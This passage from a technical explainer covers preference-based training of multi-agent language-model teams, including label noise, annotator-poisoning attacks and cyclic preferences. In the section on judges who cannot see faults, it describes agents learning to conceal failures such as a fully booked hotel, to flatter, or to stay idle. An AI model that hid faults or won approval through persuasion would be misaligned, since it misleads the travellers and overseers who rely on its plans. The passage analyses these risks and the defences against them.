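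Another option is to reverse suspect labels instead of dropping them. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a reward model disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of summaries. Training with DPO on the edited labels improved models more than training on the originals. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that correcting or smoothing suspect labels also made reinforcement learning more stable, provided the trainer could identify them accurately.

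Morimura and colleagues filter out poor answers instead. Before each pass through the data, the policy writes its own answer to every request. If a reward model scores that answer above the preferred one in the dataset, the method discards the pair, because training on it with DPO would teach the policy to write something worse than it already can.

### Preferences that are almost certain

Near-unanimous labels seem the safest kind, but small errors in them can have large effects. Suppose nobody has compared A with B, but people have compared both with itinerary C, which has no hotel. A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reward gaps add up:

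$$\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} - \log\frac{0.98}{0.02} = 4.60 - 3.89 = 0.70$$

The model therefore predicts that 67% of people prefer A to B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines what happens when training leaves a small error in the first number.

| Fitted preference for A over C | Predicted preference for A over B |
|---:|---:|
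| 98.01% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

The paper prints 0.96 for the last prediction, but its own formula gives 0.995. At 99%, a tiny error in the preference for A over C becomes an error about 22 times as large in the preference for A over B. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that, for a broad class of models based on score differences, the multiplier has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty.

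Small samples make such errors likely. In 100 comparisons of A with C, there is a 37% chance that C never wins, in which case the gap that best fits the data is infinite. DPO then has no finite target for the pair, and changing $\eta$ only rescales the gap, so the trainer has to rely on stopping early. In two-stage training, the reward model has the same problem, but its scores are finite once it is frozen, and the KL penalty limits how far the agents follow them. Direct value methods such as IPL and O-MAPL keep the gap finite from the start by penalising large implied rewards.

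When the comparator team is much stronger or weaker than the agents, nearly every label goes the same way. Comparing A with B directly is safer.

### When someone corrupts the data on purpose

Random errors partly cancel out, but errors introduced by an attacker don't. For example, a hotel chain could pay a few annotators to favour every itinerary that includes its hotels. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) work out how much harm an attacker can do to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. In their model, the attacker sees all $m$ comparisons and can rewrite a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them in any way, including the trajectories.

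Each of the $n$ agents has its own label for every pair, and the goal is a Nash equilibrium. The error is the Nash gap, the total that agents could gain if each changed only its own policy. The basic method has three steps:

1. Fit each agent's reward with a procedure that trims suspect comparisons.
2. Calculate high and low estimates of what each joint policy is worth, allowing for errors in those rewards.
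3. Choose the joint policy with the smallest estimated gap.

The guarantees depend on coverage. Uniform coverage requires the data to vary in every direction the reward could depend on, which is stronger than the unilateral coverage described earlier. The bounds below omit constants and minor factors.

| Coverage | Solution | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nash equilibrium | $n\varepsilon^{1-o(1)} + n/\sqrt{m}$ |
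| Unilateral | Nash equilibrium | $n\sqrt{\varepsilon} + n/\sqrt{m} + n/\sqrt{T_1}$ |
| Unilateral | Coarse correlated equilibrium | $n\sqrt{\varepsilon} + n/\sqrt{m} + n/\sqrt{T_1} + n^2/T_2$ |

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are numbers of computation steps, and $\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}$ is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$. More labels reduce the second term but not the first. If an attacker controls 1% of the data, the first term is about $0.01n$ with uniform coverage and $0.1n$ with unilateral coverage. In the unilateral case, making the first term ten times smaller requires a hundred times less corruption.

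The constants these bounds omit can be huge. In the uniform case, one of them grows exponentially with the number of steps and exceeds 22,000 at ten steps. The bounds therefore show how the damage scales but don't predict its size for a real team.

The first two algorithms have to search through all joint policies, which isn't feasible. The third runs much faster because it looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents act on a shared random signal, and none would gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. For example, both trip-planning agents could choose Porto on one signal and Lisbon on another. Decentralised agents would need to receive the signal when they work, for example as the same random number in both prompts.

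All the algorithms estimate rewards first, so the result covers two-stage training but not MADPO. It also relies on much the same assumptions as the earlier theorem on unilateral coverage. Language model teams don't meet these assumptions, but their trainers could still use the idea of trimming suspect labels.

### When people disagree

Sometimes no single reward fits all the labels, even when everyone labels honestly. Suppose a travel company has three kinds of customer, in an example adapted from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024). One group prefers museum trips to beach trips, the second prefers beaches to hiking, and the third prefers hiking to museums. Each group has no preference in the other two comparisons and chooses at random.

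If the groups are the same size, two-thirds of all customers choose museums over beaches, two-thirds choose beaches over hiking, and two-thirds choose hiking over museums. A reward model can't represent this cycle, because museums would need a higher score than beaches, beaches a higher score than hiking, and hiking a higher score than museums. The best it can do is give all three the same score.

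Now suppose the first group makes up 30% of customers and the other two 35% each. Beaches score slightly higher than the rest, so a policy that only maximises reward always offers beaches, although 65% of customers would choose museums over them. If the first group grew to 37%, the policy would always offer museums instead.

Munos and colleagues replace the reward with a preference model, which reads two answers and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time:

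$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write the preferred answer. In the example, it offers beaches 35% of the time, museums 35% and hiking 30%. Small changes in group size change these numbers only slightly.

The KL penalty reduces the difference between the two approaches. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that offers each trip equally often, the reward-based policy would offer beaches about 45% of the time, hiking 32% and museums 23%. This is less extreme than offering only beaches, but museums still get the smallest share.

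Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD algorithm trains the policy by generating one answer from the current policy and another from a blend of the current and starting policies. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first answer wins. This is still a two-stage method. DPO can't represent cyclic preferences because it gives each answer one implicit reward, and O-MAPL can't because it gives each trajectory one sum of rewards. According to work they cite, IPO (identity preference optimization), another direct method, approximates the Nash solution when it uses new answers during training.

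Preference models can also be more accurate than reward models. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data. When both started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the preference model scored 94.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and the reward model scored 87.8%. In the other categories, they were within two points of each other. Reasoning questions have right answers, so cycles probably don't explain the gain. Comparing two answers side by side may make mistakes easier to spot.

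A decentralised team can't easily carry out a mixed solution. If the logistics and activities agents each choose a theme independently with the probabilities above, their themes match only about a third of the time. To match reliably, both agents would need the same theme in their prompts.

### When the judge can't see the fault

A traveller who reads a finished itinerary can't tell whether the hotel has a free room or whether the activities agent invented a restaurant. Suppose the team fails to find a hotel. If it admits this in the plan, the plan is worth 1.0 to the traveller. If it lists a fully booked hotel instead, the plan is worth only 0.5, but the traveller would mistake it for a good plan worth 2.0.

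If the traveller believes that 90% of plans that look like this are sound, the second version seems to be worth $0.9 \times 2.0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 1.85$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 70% of such travellers choose it. Only 38% would choose it if they knew about the hotel. Travellers who learn to be suspicious would still prefer the plan with the hidden fault as long as more than a third of the plans that look sound really are sound.

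Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the mistake is the same each time. Filtering can make the problem worse. If one annotator in five calls the hotel to check, that annotator's labels contradict the majority, so a method that removes high-loss pairs will tend to discard the correct labels.

An idle agent is just as hard to spot. In the coding task, one agent often ignored its partner's helper function, and a judge who saw only that the program worked wouldn't notice. Giving the reward model a record of who wrote what doesn't fix this, because the labels still reflect only what the judge saw.

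Feedback can also reward agents for being agreeable or persuasive. A traveller who believes January is a good month for swimming in Porto may prefer a plan based on that belief. The activities agent can win comparisons by describing an ordinary restaurant beautifully, which is easier than finding a better one.

The three routes should respond differently to such labels. Two-stage training searches for new plans that score well, so it may find plans that hide faults in ways no labelled plan did. DPO learns from the concealment already in its pairs, although collecting new pairs in each round can reinforce that concealment. Direct value learning from recordings mostly gives more weight to concealment already in the recordings. These predictions are based on how the methods work, not on experimental results.

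The best remedy is to give the judge more information. In Kim and colleagues' health task, a rule for choosing whom to call is hard to judge by reading it, so they simulated each rule and had a language model compare the outcomes. A travel company could check the bookings before asking for a label, or ask travellers to compare trips they have taken. To discourage flattery, it could remove the descriptions and have someone other than the customer judge the plan.

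### Catching errors before they reach the agents

In two-stage training, the developer can test the frozen reward model before any agent learns from it. One test is to take 100 good itineraries, move each hotel to the wrong city and count how often the score falls. Another is to add a paragraph of flattery and check that the score doesn't rise. If the reward model fails, the developer can collect more labels and refit it before training the agents. MARLHF updates its reward model every round, so the developer has to repeat the tests after each update.

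Tests of a reward model should measure the size of score differences as well as their direction, because a noisy model can rank plans correctly but score a disastrous plan only slightly below one with a small flaw. The tests catch only faults that someone thought to test for, so the agents might later exploit the model with a plan that the tests didn't cover.

O-MAPL's Q-functions and values don't depend on the policies, so in principle a developer could also fit them first and inspect the rewards they imply before training the agents.

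MADPO has no such intermediate step. A developer can examine the pairs beforehand or test the agents afterwards, but each update trains the policies directly on the labels' errors. The implicit reward isn't a full substitute for a reward model in these tests, because in a decentralised team it can't capture conflicts between the agents' choices. Saving a copy of the agents before each round at least lets the developer undo the effects of a bad batch of labels.
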